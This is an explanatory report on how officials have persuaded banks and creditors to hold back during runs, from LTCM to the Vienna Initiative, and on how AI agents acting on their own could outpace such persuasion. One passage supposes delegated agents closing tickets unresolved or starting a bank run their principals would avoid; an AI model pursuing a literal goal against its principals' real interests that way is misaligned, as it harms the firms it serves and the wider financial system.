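# Human Coordination in Crises When AI Agents Act Faster Than Authorities

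## Why do firms in a crisis need someone to coordinate them?

A run is a rush by many firms or investors to sell or withdraw before the others do. Depositors empty a bank, lenders refuse to renew a company's loans, or funds sell into a falling market. Each may be acting sensibly, but together they can bring down a bank, a company or a whole country that would have survived if they had waited. Central banks, financial regulators and finance ministries ("authorities" for short) have often limited the damage by phoning the main firms, or gathering them in one room, and persuading them to wait. Economists call this moral suasion. A plainer name is official persuasion, which means that an authority tries to get firms to do something without ordering them to.

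To persuade a firm to do something, an official needs time and a person who can speak for the firm. Firms have begun to hand decisions to AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions on someone's behalf. An agent may act before an official has found the right phone number. How much that matters depends on what officials' calls to firms accomplish, which is easiest to see from the position of a single firm.

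### To run or to stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models the firm's choice as a simple game. A firm that runs gets 0 whether or not there is a crisis. A firm that stays pays a cost *c*, such as the cost of financing a position. If there is no crisis, it also earns *b*, which is larger than *c*. A crisis occurs when the share of investors that run, *a*, reaches the system's resilience, *θ* (theta).

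| | Crisis (a ≥ θ) | No crisis (a < θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −c | b − c |

No firm in this game gains from a crisis. If all firms stay, each earns b − c, which is more than the 0 it would get by running. But if enough others run, a firm that stays loses c, so it does better to run too. Either outcome therefore sustains itself once firms expect it. When a firm is unsure and puts the chance of no crisis at q, it expects qb − c from staying, so it stays only if q is above c/b. With c = 1 and b = 2, it runs if it thinks a crisis is more likely than not.

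One firm's exit can make exit more attractive to the rest. The standard worked example, from Diamond (2007), *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, uses bank depositors. A hundred depositors put $1 each into a bank, which buys assets that fetch $1 apiece if sold early and $2 if held. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left. Twenty-five depositors need their money early. If only they withdraw, the bank sells 32 of its assets and each of the other 75 gets $1.81. If some of those 75 also withdraw early, the rest get less. By Diamond's formula, each depositor who waits gets about $1.63 after 40 early withdrawals and $1.44 after 50. The tipping point is 56.25%, where waiting and leaving both pay $1.28, and by the 79th withdrawal the bank has nothing left. The assets' early and late values are the same throughout. A depositor who knows the bank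 is sound therefore still has good reason to run after reading a false newspaper story about it, if she thinks the others will believe the story.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work out which of the two outcomes occurs by giving each player a slightly inaccurate private reading of the system's strength, θ. A player whose reading is exactly at the tipping point cannot tell how many others will run, and its best reply is to treat every share, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share running is below θ is then θ, so staying is worthwhile only if θ is at least c/b. Danielsson and Uthemann arrive at the same threshold. With c = 1 and b = 2 again, and nearly exact readings, firms run whenever θ is below 0.5. At θ = 0.4, it would take two fifths of the market to break the system. Every firm would earn 1 if all stayed, but they all run and earn 0, a loss that a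 coordinator could prevent.

Unlike in real markets, the last firm out in the table does as well as the first. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, the banks that had lent to it all held much the same shares as security. Danielsson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, that the two quickest banks, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, escaped with small losses. The two that took longest to act fared far worse, with Credit Suisse losing $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. A firm that knows about those losses will not wait until it is certain before it sells.

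### What a standstill does

A standstill is an agreement among creditors or traders not to withdraw, sell or seize collateral for a stated time. The game shows why it can work even when not everyone signs. If a share s of the market is certain to stay, at most 1 − s can run, so no crisis is possible when θ is larger than 1 − s.

If θ is again 0.4, a commitment from 65% of the market is enough, because the other 35% cannot reach 40% even if they all leave. (These numbers are invented for illustration; nobody has measured θ for an actual market.) Once that commitment is in place, the other firms have no reason to leave, since staying yields b − c for certain. The authority therefore has to win over only about two thirds of the market.

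These are shares of money, so the number of calls depends on who holds it. A dozen conversations might be enough if a dozen banks account for the 65%, but if thousands of bondholders do, there may be nobody to call. *Debt Workouts for Corporates, Banks and Countries* (Clementi, 2001) raised this difficulty about lending to emerging economies, where bondholders had replaced a fairly small group of banks.

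The result also depends heavily on committed firms being certain to stay. If one in ten of them breaks its promise, only 58.5% of firms stay, 41.5% may run, and a crisis is possible again. If θ is really 0.3, the authority needs more than 70% to stay. Officials in the middle of a crisis don't know θ or the rate of broken promises well, so they presumably want a good margin.

The others also have to believe in the commitment. Diamond's bank could stop its run by refusing to pay out more than 25 early withdrawals. Every patient depositor would then be sure of $1.81, so no run would start and the bank would never have to use the limit. But Diamond notes that it is hard to convince depositors beforehand that the bank will impose the limit at the right time. An authority can help by making the commitment public. Morris and Shin point out that a public announcement influences people more than its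 content alone would justify, because each listener also learns what the others have heard. A central bank uses this effect when it gathers the main lenders in one room, where each lender sees the others agree.

South Korea's crisis in late 1997 fits the game closely. According to Haldane and Kruger's *The Resolution of International Financial Crises* (2001), a large package of official loans did little to slow the flight of capital. Debtors and creditors reached a solution only after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in the main US banks to convince them that renewing their loans was in their own interest, because they could not all get out at once.

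A serious objection to standstills is that a firm that expects one tomorrow has a reason to run today. Haldane and Kruger reply that investors with short horizons will rush out under any arrangement, while those with longer horizons gain from an orderly pause and so have less reason to leave. Clementi accepted much the same reply, but only if authorities used standstills sparingly and in tightly defined circumstances. Neither reply is backed by data, and which group of investors is larger will vary by market.

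### Four official tools

An authority that wants to stop a run can persuade firms, order them, spend public money, or rely on a standing rule.

Orders can bind even unwilling firms, but only if a law that applies to those firms backs them. Haldane and Kruger considered a statutory standstill for governments that cannot pay their debts. They found that it would require changing the law in every jurisdiction where a creditor might try to enforce a contract. They called that "a formidable exercise" and settled for guidelines.

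Public money can counter a run by replacing the cash that people withdraw. The classic source is a lender of last resort, which Humphrey's *Lender of Last Resort* describes as a central bank that makes emergency loans to sound banks short of cash, at penalty rates and against good collateral. Ideally, the announcement alone calms the panic and the central bank lends nothing. The standing worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when one expects someone else to bear the loss. The money can also run out. Haldane and Kruger saw neither the capacity nor the political will to let the International Monetary Fund lend without limit at the necessary speed.

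Deposit insurance is the best-known standing rule. It removes depositors' reason to run, and because a law commits the government to pay, they need not guess what officials will decide during a crisis. Diamond considers this its advantage over central bank lending, which is discretionary, but warns that the guarantee can create bad incentives where regulation is poor. A rule also covers only the cases its drafters thought of; deposit insurance, for example, does not protect hedge funds.

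The remaining option is persuasion, which the Bank of England used under the "London Approach". This arrangement developed in the late 1970s with the Bank's encouragement. When banks learned that a corporate borrower was in trouble, they kept their loans in place until they had reliable information and a collective view of whether to rescue it. The arrangement had no statutory force, as the Bank's Pen Kent stressed in his November 1992 speech *The London Approach*, and even an overwhelming majority could not compel a minority to join. A bank could therefore hold out in the hope that the others would take over its share of the lending, but the banks it frustrated might do the same to it in a later case. The Bank acted as a go-between, and Kent said in a 1994 speech that its authority came from the banks themselves. During the recession of the early 1990s, the Bank took an active part in about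 160 rescues involving several lenders, according to *The London Approach and trading in distressed debt* (Bank of England, 1996).

*The invisible hand of the government*, by Ongena, Popov and Van Horen, lists several likely motives for a bank to do what its government asks, including fear of closer supervision or a lost licence, hope of a later favour, the bank's own interest in the outcome, and a sense of duty. The paper also provides some of the better evidence that such persuasion affects where banks put their money. It uses monthly records for 60 banks in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain to compare domestic and foreign-owned banks during the euro area's debt crisis. In months when a government had a lot of old debt to refinance, domestic banks bought considerably more of its bonds than foreign-owned ones did. Governments had mostly fixed those repayment dates years earlier,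 so the timing is hard to explain by the banks' own demand for bonds. However, no data set records governments' calls to banks, so Ongena and colleagues infer the persuasion from the purchases. The example is also uncomfortable because the governments were helping themselves, and the domestic banks went on to lend less to households, at higher rates.

Persuasion is the only one of the four tools that needs no new legal powers and that officials can adapt to a case no rule foresaw. They did this in 1998, when the New York Fed brought together the creditors of a failing hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management. Other tools can work better in theory. *Bail out or work out?* (2004), a Bank of England working paper, compares remedies in a theoretical model and ranks lending coordinated through creditor committees below both payment standstills and last-resort loans when the trouble is a shortage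 of cash. But those two tools help only if they are available when the crisis comes.

### Handing the decision to software

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes its definition of delegation from a 1976 paper by the economists Jensen and Meckling, in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives it some authority to decide. The principal can never write down everything it wants, so a software agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Similarly, an agent told to protect a bank's cash might start a run that the bank would much rather avoid.

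Whether an official can reach a person who decides on a firm's trades depends on how much authority the firm has given its AI system. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes four levels of authority in trading. The system may fetch market data, propose trades, submit orders that a person has approved, or execute trades and adapt them on its own. All four can use the same underlying model. At the first three levels, a person still decides whether to sell and an official can phone that person, but at the fourth, the person has left that decision to the system.

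Computers have traded on their own for decades and have sometimes made crises worse, as when automatic selling programs contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, AI agents act more broadly and adapt more than these older algorithms. A typical high-frequency trading program pursues a narrow goal in a single security, or in a pair that moves together. An AI agent can pursue a complex goal across many markets, take in wider context, and change its strategy as it learns from the other participants, though some older programs also adapt a little. This affects what an official can learn by phoning a firm. If a program follows a fixed rule, the firm's staff can usually look up what it will do if prices fall by 5% and tell the official. But the staff may not know what an agent will do until it has acted, because it has a goal and several ways to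 reach it, such as selling bonds, calling in loans or pulling funding from another bank.

Authorities have started to treat such systems as a separate category. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries, asked for comments on 12 proposed practices for adopting AI. Its report defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex high-level goals, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

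Firms have not yet handed decisions over to AI completely. Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England said in *Agents of change* that, as of mid-2026, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Breeden added that this could change quickly and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Danielsson says bank treasuries, the departments that manage a bank's cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. His slides give no figures, and using AI is not the same as letting it decide. But the treasury decides whether a bank runs or stays, so an official would want to speak to its head. If that person no longer makes the decision, it is unclear how officials could persuade the bank to stay.

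## When have officials persuaded firms to hold back or act together?

Officials' best-documented attempts to persuade firms to hold back or act together date from before firms gave such decisions to AI agents, so officials could always call a person. Four attempts worked at least partly: New York in October 1987, South Korea in the winter of 1997–98, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in September 1998, and eastern Europe in 2009. Efforts to save Lehman Brothers in 2008 and First Republic in 2023 failed. Talks among Archegos's lenders in 2021, which no official had convened, also failed.

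### Two requests to keep lending

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%. Securities firms had to pay clearing houses for their customers' losses before the customers had paid them, so they needed large bank loans just when banks had most reason to doubt repayment. Before the market opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve said it was ready to supply cash to the financial system. Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Fed, and his colleagues phoned the heads of the big New York banks and urged them to keep lending to securities firms. John Reed, the chairman of Citicorp, later said that after Corrigan's call his bank's loans to these firms reached $1.4 billion that Tuesday, compared with the usual $200 million to $400 million. *Clearing and Settlement during the Crash* (Bernanke 1990) reports that the ten largest New York banks nearly doubled their lending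 to securities firms that week. No major securities firm or clearing house failed.

Bernanke adds that these loans must have looked unprofitable to each bank acting alone, since otherwise the Fed would not have had to ask. But the Fed was also supplying the banks with cash and pushing short-term interest rates down, which made it easier for them to agree. It is unclear how much of the lending came from the phone calls and how much from the cash.

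By late December 1997, official aid to South Korea had not stopped foreign banks from collecting their short-term loans to Korean banks as these fell due, and the central bank had only a few billion dollars of usable reserves left. William McDonough, Corrigan's successor, gathered the largest US lenders and asked them to roll over their loans, renewing each one when it came due. Authorities in Europe and Japan asked the same of their own banks. On 24 December the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a group of governments offered to bring forward $10 billion of their aid alongside the rollover.

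The banks' first promise was temporary, but it gave Korea and its creditors time to negotiate. On 28 January 1998, five weeks later, Korea and its main creditors agreed to exchange about $24 billion of short-term debt for loans of one to three years. The new loans paid 2.25 to 2.75 percentage points more than the London interbank rate. By April banks had exchanged nearly $22 billion. The promise also needed policing. Officials in the Asian crisis tracked individual creditors' exposures daily and pressed those that might leave to stay, according to Mark Allen's chronology in the European Investment Bank's *Ten years of the Vienna Initiative* (2019). In return, the banks received a Korean government guarantee on the new loans.

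### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

No public money backed the request in the third case, so it is the clearest test of persuasion among the four successes. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) used borrowed money to bet that unusual price gaps between similar assets, such as corporate and government bonds, would close. It had earned more than 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts, investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened all at once. On 2 September LTCM's partners wrote to their investors that the fund had lost 52% since January and needed new capital, and within days the letter was common knowledge.

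McDonough (1998) told Congress that the fund LTCM made the first contact, when its partners phoned him early in September to report their difficulties. On Friday 18 September, with no new investors in sight, he called senior Wall Street figures to ask about the markets in general, and everyone he reached brought up LTCM unprompted. That Sunday Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, visited the fund's offices with a Treasury official and learned that its positions were much larger than the market thought. They had to rely on what the partners told them, as the Fed had no legal authority over LTCM and never examined its books, according to GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), a letter from Congress's audit office.

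LTCM had more than 75 creditors and trading partners. If it defaulted, each could cancel its contracts with the fund and sell any collateral it held. One firm could have done this at close to the market price, but not dozens at once. McDonough expected several billion dollars of direct losses but said these alone would not have justified the Fed's involvement. He feared that the rush would also hurt investors who had never dealt with LTCM, and that some credit markets might stop working for a day or longer.

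Fisher invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the three firms that seemed to know LTCM's situation best, to an early meeting on Tuesday 22 September. They would have preferred to find a buyer for LTCM. Two working groups went to LTCM's offices in Connecticut to see whether firms could take over its bond and share positions, while a third outlined a joint investment by the creditors. The Swiss bank UBS joined the three firms in this work. By the afternoon the first two groups had concluded that their ideas would not work. The four firms settled draft terms at the New York Fed from 7 p.m., and at 8.30 p.m. a wider meeting of 13 firms began. Fisher explained why they had to avoid a disorderly collapse, and the firms agreed to come back at ten the next morning.

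Minutes before the creditors were due to start, one of the four core firms told McDonough that a group of investors was about to bid for the whole portfolio. American Banker's *Hedge Fund Rescue Raises Questions About Safety Net* named the reported bidders as Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer AIG and Goldman Sachs, and raised the question of whether the Fed had known about them. McDonough testified that he had phoned one of the bidders to check. Because he regarded the creditors' plan as a last resort, he sent the creditors away at 10.50 until the bid was settled. By 12.30 the offer had lapsed without LTCM accepting it. The creditors returned shortly after one o'clock and argued over terms for five hours before 14 firms agreed to pay, about a day and a half after the first meeting.

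The 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion on 28 September and received 90% of the fund. Eleven paid around $300 million each, Société Générale paid $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers paid $100 million each.

Two of the firms in the talks, Bear Stearns and the French bank Crédit Agricole, refused to contribute. Bear Stearns probably knew LTCM better than most firms did, because it was the fund's prime broker (the firm that lends to a hedge fund and handles its trades) and cleared its US futures. By most accounts, its management felt that it already carried enough risk in that role. If both firms had joined the 11 large contributors in providing $3.3 billion, each would have paid about $254 million instead of $300 million. The 11 evidently thought an orderly outcome was worth the extra $46 million each. The dozens of smaller creditors who were not invited paid nothing.

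A committee from six of the firms took charge of the fund and wound down its positions. By 16 December 1999, the consortium had recovered its $3.6 billion investment.

McDonough insisted that "no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone". Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, told the same hearing that the aim was to make an orderly private solution more likely and "not to dictate the path", in testimony published by the Federal Reserve Board (1998). Fed officials stayed out of the talks about terms. But GAO notes that the New York Fed supervised three of the 14 firms, Bankers Trust, Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan, and that some observers worried about undue pressure. A bank could fear its supervisor's reaction even if no one threatened it. Bear Stearns may have found it easier to refuse because, as a securities firm, it answered mainly to a different regulator. But the same was true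 of Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, which paid in full, so fear of the supervisor can't fully explain why firms contributed.

### Was the LTCM rescue worth it?

If the Fed was protecting the big banks from failure, someone in the markets should have been worried about those banks. Furfine (2001), in *The costs and benefits of moral suasion*, looked for signs of that worry in the market where US banks lend to each other overnight without collateral. Lenders there stop lending to a risky bank rather than charge it much more, because even a 1% chance of default by the next day would call for an annual interest premium of 3,678%. If lenders thought LTCM's collapse might cause its creditors to fail, those creditors should have had trouble borrowing.

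Furfine inferred the loans from payments between banks. If Bank A sends Bank B $10 million on Tuesday and gets $10,001,527.78 back on Wednesday, that is almost certainly an overnight loan at 5.5%. He searched roughly 375,000 payments a day and found 781,675 such loans in 1998. He then compared nine commercial banks from the rescue with other active borrowers, 164 banks in all. He measured each bank against its own normal level in the first half of the year and allowed for size, complexity, usual riskiness and German ownership, since German banks had lent heavily to Russia.

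From 18 September, when the Fed stepped in, to 23 September, the nine banks borrowed less relative to other very large banks, by 0.42 standard deviations, though this result is statistically weak. They still had willing lenders. They lent out 0.66 standard deviations more than usual and accepted nearly 0.05 percentage points less interest to do it, whereas a bank struggling to borrow would keep its cash. Furfine concludes that the nine were cutting their risks by choice and that lenders never seriously doubted them.

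Lenders may simply have been counting on a government bailout of any big bank in trouble. Furfine calculates that if a bank's chance of failing overnight rose by 1 in 20,000 and it could offer at most an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest, a lender would need to be more than 86% confident of a bailout. That seems high, given that Congress had tightened the rules on bailouts in 1991.

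A call meant to calm firms can also alarm them, which is another possible explanation for the timing. The nine banks changed their behaviour only once the Fed was involved, and Furfine suggests they may have taken its involvement as a sign that LTCM's problems were worse than they had thought.

Furfine also looked for harmful side effects of the rescue. From 24 September to the end of the year, the overnight rates paid by large, complex US banks fell by 0.042 percentage points, while the nine rescuers' rates rose by 0.038. The two groups had previously paid similar premiums, and a gap of about 0.08 points is large in this market. Lenders may have come to expect the Fed to step in for any large, complex bank, in which case the rescue created moral hazard even though the Fed spent no money. Or the banks that had avoided LTCM may just have looked better run. Furfine acknowledges that the data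 fit both explanations. *The Costs and Benefits of Moral Suasion* (Furfine, 2006), the peer-reviewed version, also reports the fall in rates for banks outside the rescue.

The first finding weakens the Fed's case less than it may seem to. McDonough said he worried that credit markets would seize up and businesses would pay more to borrow. Banks can survive that while the economy suffers, and the harm would not show up in overnight loans between banks. The study does undermine the popular story that the New York Fed saved Wall Street's banks from collapse.

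### The Vienna letters

By 2008, western European banks owned most of the banking system in many countries of central and eastern Europe. They had borrowed cheaply at home and lent the money through their subsidiaries there, often in foreign currencies. When funding became scarce that autumn, each parent bank had a reason to withdraw its money. If they all did, local currencies would fall, households with foreign-currency mortgages would default, and the subsidiaries would lose much of their value.

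Here too the firms went to the officials first. On 27 November 2008 the chairmen of six banking groups (Erste, Intesa Sanpaolo, KBC, Raiffeisen, Société Générale and UniCredit) wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20 group of large economies to ask for help. Some banks also approached the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which is owned mainly by governments. In *Global financial crisis*, Berglöf and Nagy Mohacsi recall that the EBRD could have dealt with each request separately but saw that whole banking systems were in danger. On 23 January 2009 the EBRD and Austria's finance ministry brought together officials from about seven host countries and six home countries in Vienna. The arrangement that grew out of this meeting became known as the Vienna Initiative.

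Officials asked each parent bank to commit in writing, country by country, to maintain its overall lending to its subsidiary there and to add capital if a stress test showed a need. The banks would have preferred to make one promise for the whole region, so that they could move money to wherever it was most useful. Officials refused because they could hardly have monitored such a promise, and a bank might have kept it while withdrawing money from a country that was not yet in trouble. Banks made formal agreements covering Bosnia-Herzegovina, Hungary, Romania and Serbia. Latvia got only an informal understanding, which Sweden's central bank helped to secure from the Nordic parent banks. Ukraine got no formal agreement because its IMF programme had run into problems.

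Unlike the LTCM creditors, these banks were also offered financial support to stay. In February 2009 the EBRD, the European Investment Bank and the World Bank Group announced €24.5 billion for the region over two years, some of it to help parent banks stay. They had disbursed €16.3 billion by the end of September and €33 billion by the end of 2010, often on condition that the recipient bank remained engaged. The IMF and the European Union were also lending to several of the region's governments.

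When the participants reviewed the banks' exposure in September 2009, ten months after the chairmen's letter, it had fallen somewhat in Latvia and Hungary, stayed roughly the same in Romania and Serbia, and risen in Bosnia-Herzegovina. The commitments lapsed when the countries' official loan programmes ended, and by then the banks were under less pressure to leave.

### Did the banks that signed keep lending?

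Those country totals do not show that the letters mattered, since the banks might have stayed anyway. De Haas and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the herd*, therefore compared credit growth at more than 350 individual banks in emerging Europe. They divided the banks into domestic banks, foreign-owned banks whose parents took part in the Vienna Initiative, and other foreign-owned banks. Both domestic and foreign banks cut credit sharply in the crisis, but those whose parents took part were relatively stable lenders.

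Officials in Vienna had worried that a parent bank might keep its commitment in Romania by pulling money out of a country where it had signed none. De Haas and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence of it. An earlier version of the study, *Foreign Banks and the Vienna Initiative*, published by the IMF in 2012, used a different sample of 1,294 banks and also found that the participants were relatively stable lenders.

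The main weakness of this evidence is that banks were not randomly assigned to sign. Only 17 banking groups took part, and Glocker and Url (2025), in *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism*, find that banks with weaker balance sheets in 2008 were more likely to do so. In one respect this strengthens the De Haas result, because one would expect weak banks to cut lending the most. But banks with a lot invested in the region had more reason both to sign and to stay. Participants could also get official funding, so comparing them with other banks measures the combined effect of the promise and the money. Separating the two would require data on banks that made the promise without getting the money, or got the money without making the promise.

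According to Glocker and Url's summary of other research, one study found that lending shrank despite the initiative, while another found milder declines in the countries the initiative targeted. Both findings can be true, because lending could have fallen further without the initiative.

Glocker and Url studied the daily share prices of 55 western European banks. After removing the effect of global and national market movements, they found that investors had been treating the banks that joined the initiative as a group, so that bad sentiment towards one went with bad sentiment towards the others. Announcements under the initiative weakened that pattern. If this is right, the letters worked partly by influencing investors, because those who feared that a bank's rivals would leave Hungary could now read that the rivals had promised to stay.

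### Three attempts that failed

Ten years after LTCM, the meeting on Lehman Brothers began in much the same way and in the same building. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, called in the heads of the main Wall Street firms, told them there would be no public money, and asked them to find a private solution before markets opened on Monday. One likely buyer, Bank of America, turned to Merrill Lynch instead. The other, the British bank Barclays, wanted Lehman without its worst property assets, so the other firms would have to finance those.

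According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, officials had persuaded the firms by Sunday morning to agree in outline to put up tens of billions of dollars to help Barclays, a competitor, buy Lehman. The deal broke down because nobody in the room could guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete. British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote before giving that guarantee, and the UK regulator would not waive the requirement. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

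Whether the Fed could have lent to Lehman instead is still disputed. Its leaders said they lacked the legal authority because Lehman had too little good collateral, but Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that the collateral was sufficient. On the Monday officials tried persuasion again, asking J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs to organise a private loan of about $75 billion for AIG. By Tuesday it was clear that banks would not provide it, and the Fed lent $85 billion itself. The LTCM rescue had required only $3.6 billion, from firms that were not short of cash themselves.

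Archegos itself, rather than an official like Fisher or Geithner, called its lenders together. The fund, which managed one family's fortune, had built up huge positions in a few shares through several prime brokers, each of which saw only its own part. On a call on the evening of Thursday 25 March 2021, Archegos told the brokers that it had about $120 billion of positions and only $9–10 billion of its own money left, according to the report that Credit Suisse's board commissioned and published that July. It asked for a standstill while it sold the positions gradually.

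The brokers reached no agreement. On Friday some of them, including Credit Suisse, were still interested in an orderly joint sale, while others were already selling shares in enormous blocks. The banks lost more than $10 billion between them, and the two slowest to sell bore most of the loss. An official convener might have brought them to an agreement, since half a dozen firms is a small group by the standards of 1998. But the creditors who met over LTCM had nearly three weeks' warning that the fund was in trouble, while Archegos's brokers learned its full size the night before the selling began. An official would have had to find out about the problem, gather the firms and persuade them overnight.

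In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in about two days, customers began to leave First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy clients. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen discussed a private rescue with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and Dimon recruited other banks. Within days, on 16 March, 11 banks said they would deposit $30 billion at First Republic for an initial 120 days. Four put in $5 billion each, two put in $2.5 billion each and five put in $1 billion each. The deposits were uninsured, and much of their purpose was to reassure other depositors by showing that the country's largest banks were willing to risk their money there.

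The 11 banks' deposits in First Republic may have stopped the run. The bank reported that withdrawals had largely settled by the end of March. But by then customers had taken out about $100 billion, more than three times what the 11 banks put in, and First Republic had replaced much of the money with expensive borrowing. Its mortgages still earned the low fixed rates of earlier years, so it was heading for losses even if nobody else left. After it published its figures on 24 April, depositors began to leave again, and its share price fell by about half the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 1 May, 46 days after the banks had announced the deposits, and sold it to JPMorgan Chase.

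First Republic's failure differed from Lehman's and Archegos's because every firm that officials wanted took part and kept its promise. A standstill saves a bank that would be sound if everyone waited, as in Diamond's example of the false newspaper story, but First Republic was no longer such a bank by April.

### What the cases cannot show

We can't estimate how often persuasion works from these four partial successes and three failures, because they are well known only for being dramatic or because a legislature or a board demanded an account afterwards. If an official persuades two banks by phone to renew a loan and nothing further happens, nobody holds a hearing. Few of the Bank of England's 160 or so rescues in the early 1990s can have left a record like McDonough's hour-by-hour testimony, so many quiet successes may be missing. Requests that firms ignored without any harm are probably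 missing too. The missing successes make persuasion look less effective than it is and the missing refusals have the opposite effect, but nobody knows which gap is larger.

Much of the record also comes from the people who did the persuading. McDonough was defending his decision to Congress eight days after the deal, and Berglöf and Nagy Mohacsi helped to organise the initiative they describe. GAO was more independent and questioned the LTCM consortium's members as well as the Fed, but it had to rely on people's recollections of private conversations. A banker who felt threatened by a supervisor might not want to tell an auditor.

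Even a perfect record would not show what would have happened without the calls. Boris Vujčić, the Croatian central bank governor who chaired the Vienna Initiative, admits this about the initiative in the European Investment Bank's volume, though he considers it a success. Comparisons between banks, like that of De Haas and colleagues, get closer to an answer, but they are possible only when some firms made a commitment and others did not. In 1987, in Korea and in Vienna, public money arrived along with the request, so their effects are hard to separate. Even after the LTCM rescue, the Fed cut interest rates at the end of September 1998 and again in October, so the calm that followed has at least two possible causes.

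## What did persuasion depend on, and how much time did it need?

Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show what officials relied on. The officials dealt with a few people who could commit their firms and expected to meet them again. Those people could find out whether officials had asked the other firms too, and whether the others were keeping their word. In most cases, much of the money also could not leave until a night or weekend had passed or a repayment date had arrived.

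### A few people who can commit their firms

No official in these cases persuaded a large group. LTCM had more than 75 creditors and trading partners, but Peter Fisher began with three of them and never had to deal with more than about 16. The Vienna Initiative involved 17 banking groups. A small group does not guarantee success, since coordination failed at Archegos with only about half a dozen brokers.

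The number of depositors an official would have to persuade to stop a bank run depends on how concentrated the deposits are. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) gives figures for three US banks that suffered runs in 2022 and 2023. At Silvergate, which served cryptocurrency firms, the ten largest depositors held 48% of deposits. At Signature, the 60 largest held 40%. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the ten largest held only 8%, although they had $1.3 billion each on average. An official might conceivably have phoned Silvergate's ten largest depositors, but SVB had no similarly short list of people to call who held so much of its deposits.

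Many of SVB's depositors were start-ups that shared the same venture capital investors, some of whom advised them to withdraw. An official could have tried phoning the investors, who were far fewer than the depositors. But an investor can usually only advise a start-up's finance chief, and officials need someone who can make a promise on the firm's behalf. Barclays executives could not do this in 2008, because guaranteeing Lehman's trades required a shareholder vote. But participants in the LTCM talks could commit $300 million each by the end of an afternoon.

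### Promises that others can check

A firm that has agreed to wait wants to know that the others are waiting too. Officials checked this themselves in the Asian crisis and in Vienna. Checking was easier in the LTCM rescue because each firm owed one payment on one date, and everyone would have noticed a missing one. Archegos's brokers could only guess who was making the block sales on Friday morning.

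Without a promise to enforce, however, seeing what others do can speed up a run. Silvergate's clients paid each other in real time over the bank's own network, so they could tell when a trading partner had stopped using it. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses confidential payment records to show that something similar happened among banks in March 2023. Much of the money leaving weaker banks went to the largest ones, so they knew early who was in trouble. On Monday 13 March, the largest banks reduced their own payments to the banks suffering runs, but not to others.

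Public information can help officials persuade firms, but it can also contribute to a run. When officials gather bankers in one room or publish a letter, each firm learns that they have asked the others too. But Cipriani and colleagues find that banks with publicly traded shares were much more likely to suffer a run, probably because a falling share price gave all their depositors the same signal. On Friday 10 March, most withdrawals from the affected banks came after the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that SVB had failed.

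### A relationship that will continue

The best evidence that banks comply because they expect to deal with the government again comes from the euro area's debt crisis. Ongena and colleagues compared domestic banks with each other and with foreign-owned ones. Sixteen of the 46 domestic banks had received government help around the time of the 2008 crisis, and these were more likely than the rest to buy their government's bonds in months when it had a lot of debt to refinance. Banks that were small or short of capital or cash were also more likely to do so. Neither state ownership nor having politicians on the board made a measurable difference. This suggests that banks complied because they owed the government a favour or expected to need one.

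Such leverage is limited when an authority would have to rescue a firm for the system's sake, because it cannot credibly threaten to let that firm fail. Bear Stearns refused to contribute to the LTCM rescue in 1998. The Fed had an obvious chance to punish it in March 2008, when Bear Stearns ran out of cash. Instead, the New York Fed lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy the firm, because its sudden failure would have hurt everyone else.

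### Adding up the time

Officials have to notice the problem, verify how bad it is, convene the firms, get them to agree and make sure they follow through. McDonough's record of the LTCM rescue is detailed enough to show how long each stage took.

| Stage | Began | Ended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Fund's letter to investors, 2 September | McDonough's calls to Wall Street, Friday 18 September | 16 days |
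| Verifying | Friday 18 September | Visit to the fund's offices, Sunday 20 September | 2 days |
| Convening | Sunday 20 September | Meeting of 13 firms, 8.30 p.m. on Tuesday 22 September | 2 days |
| Agreeing | 8.30 p.m. on Tuesday 22 September | Deal among 14 firms, about 6 p.m. on Wednesday 23 September | 21 to 22 hours |
| Carrying out | Wednesday 23 September | Payment, Monday 28 September | 5 days |

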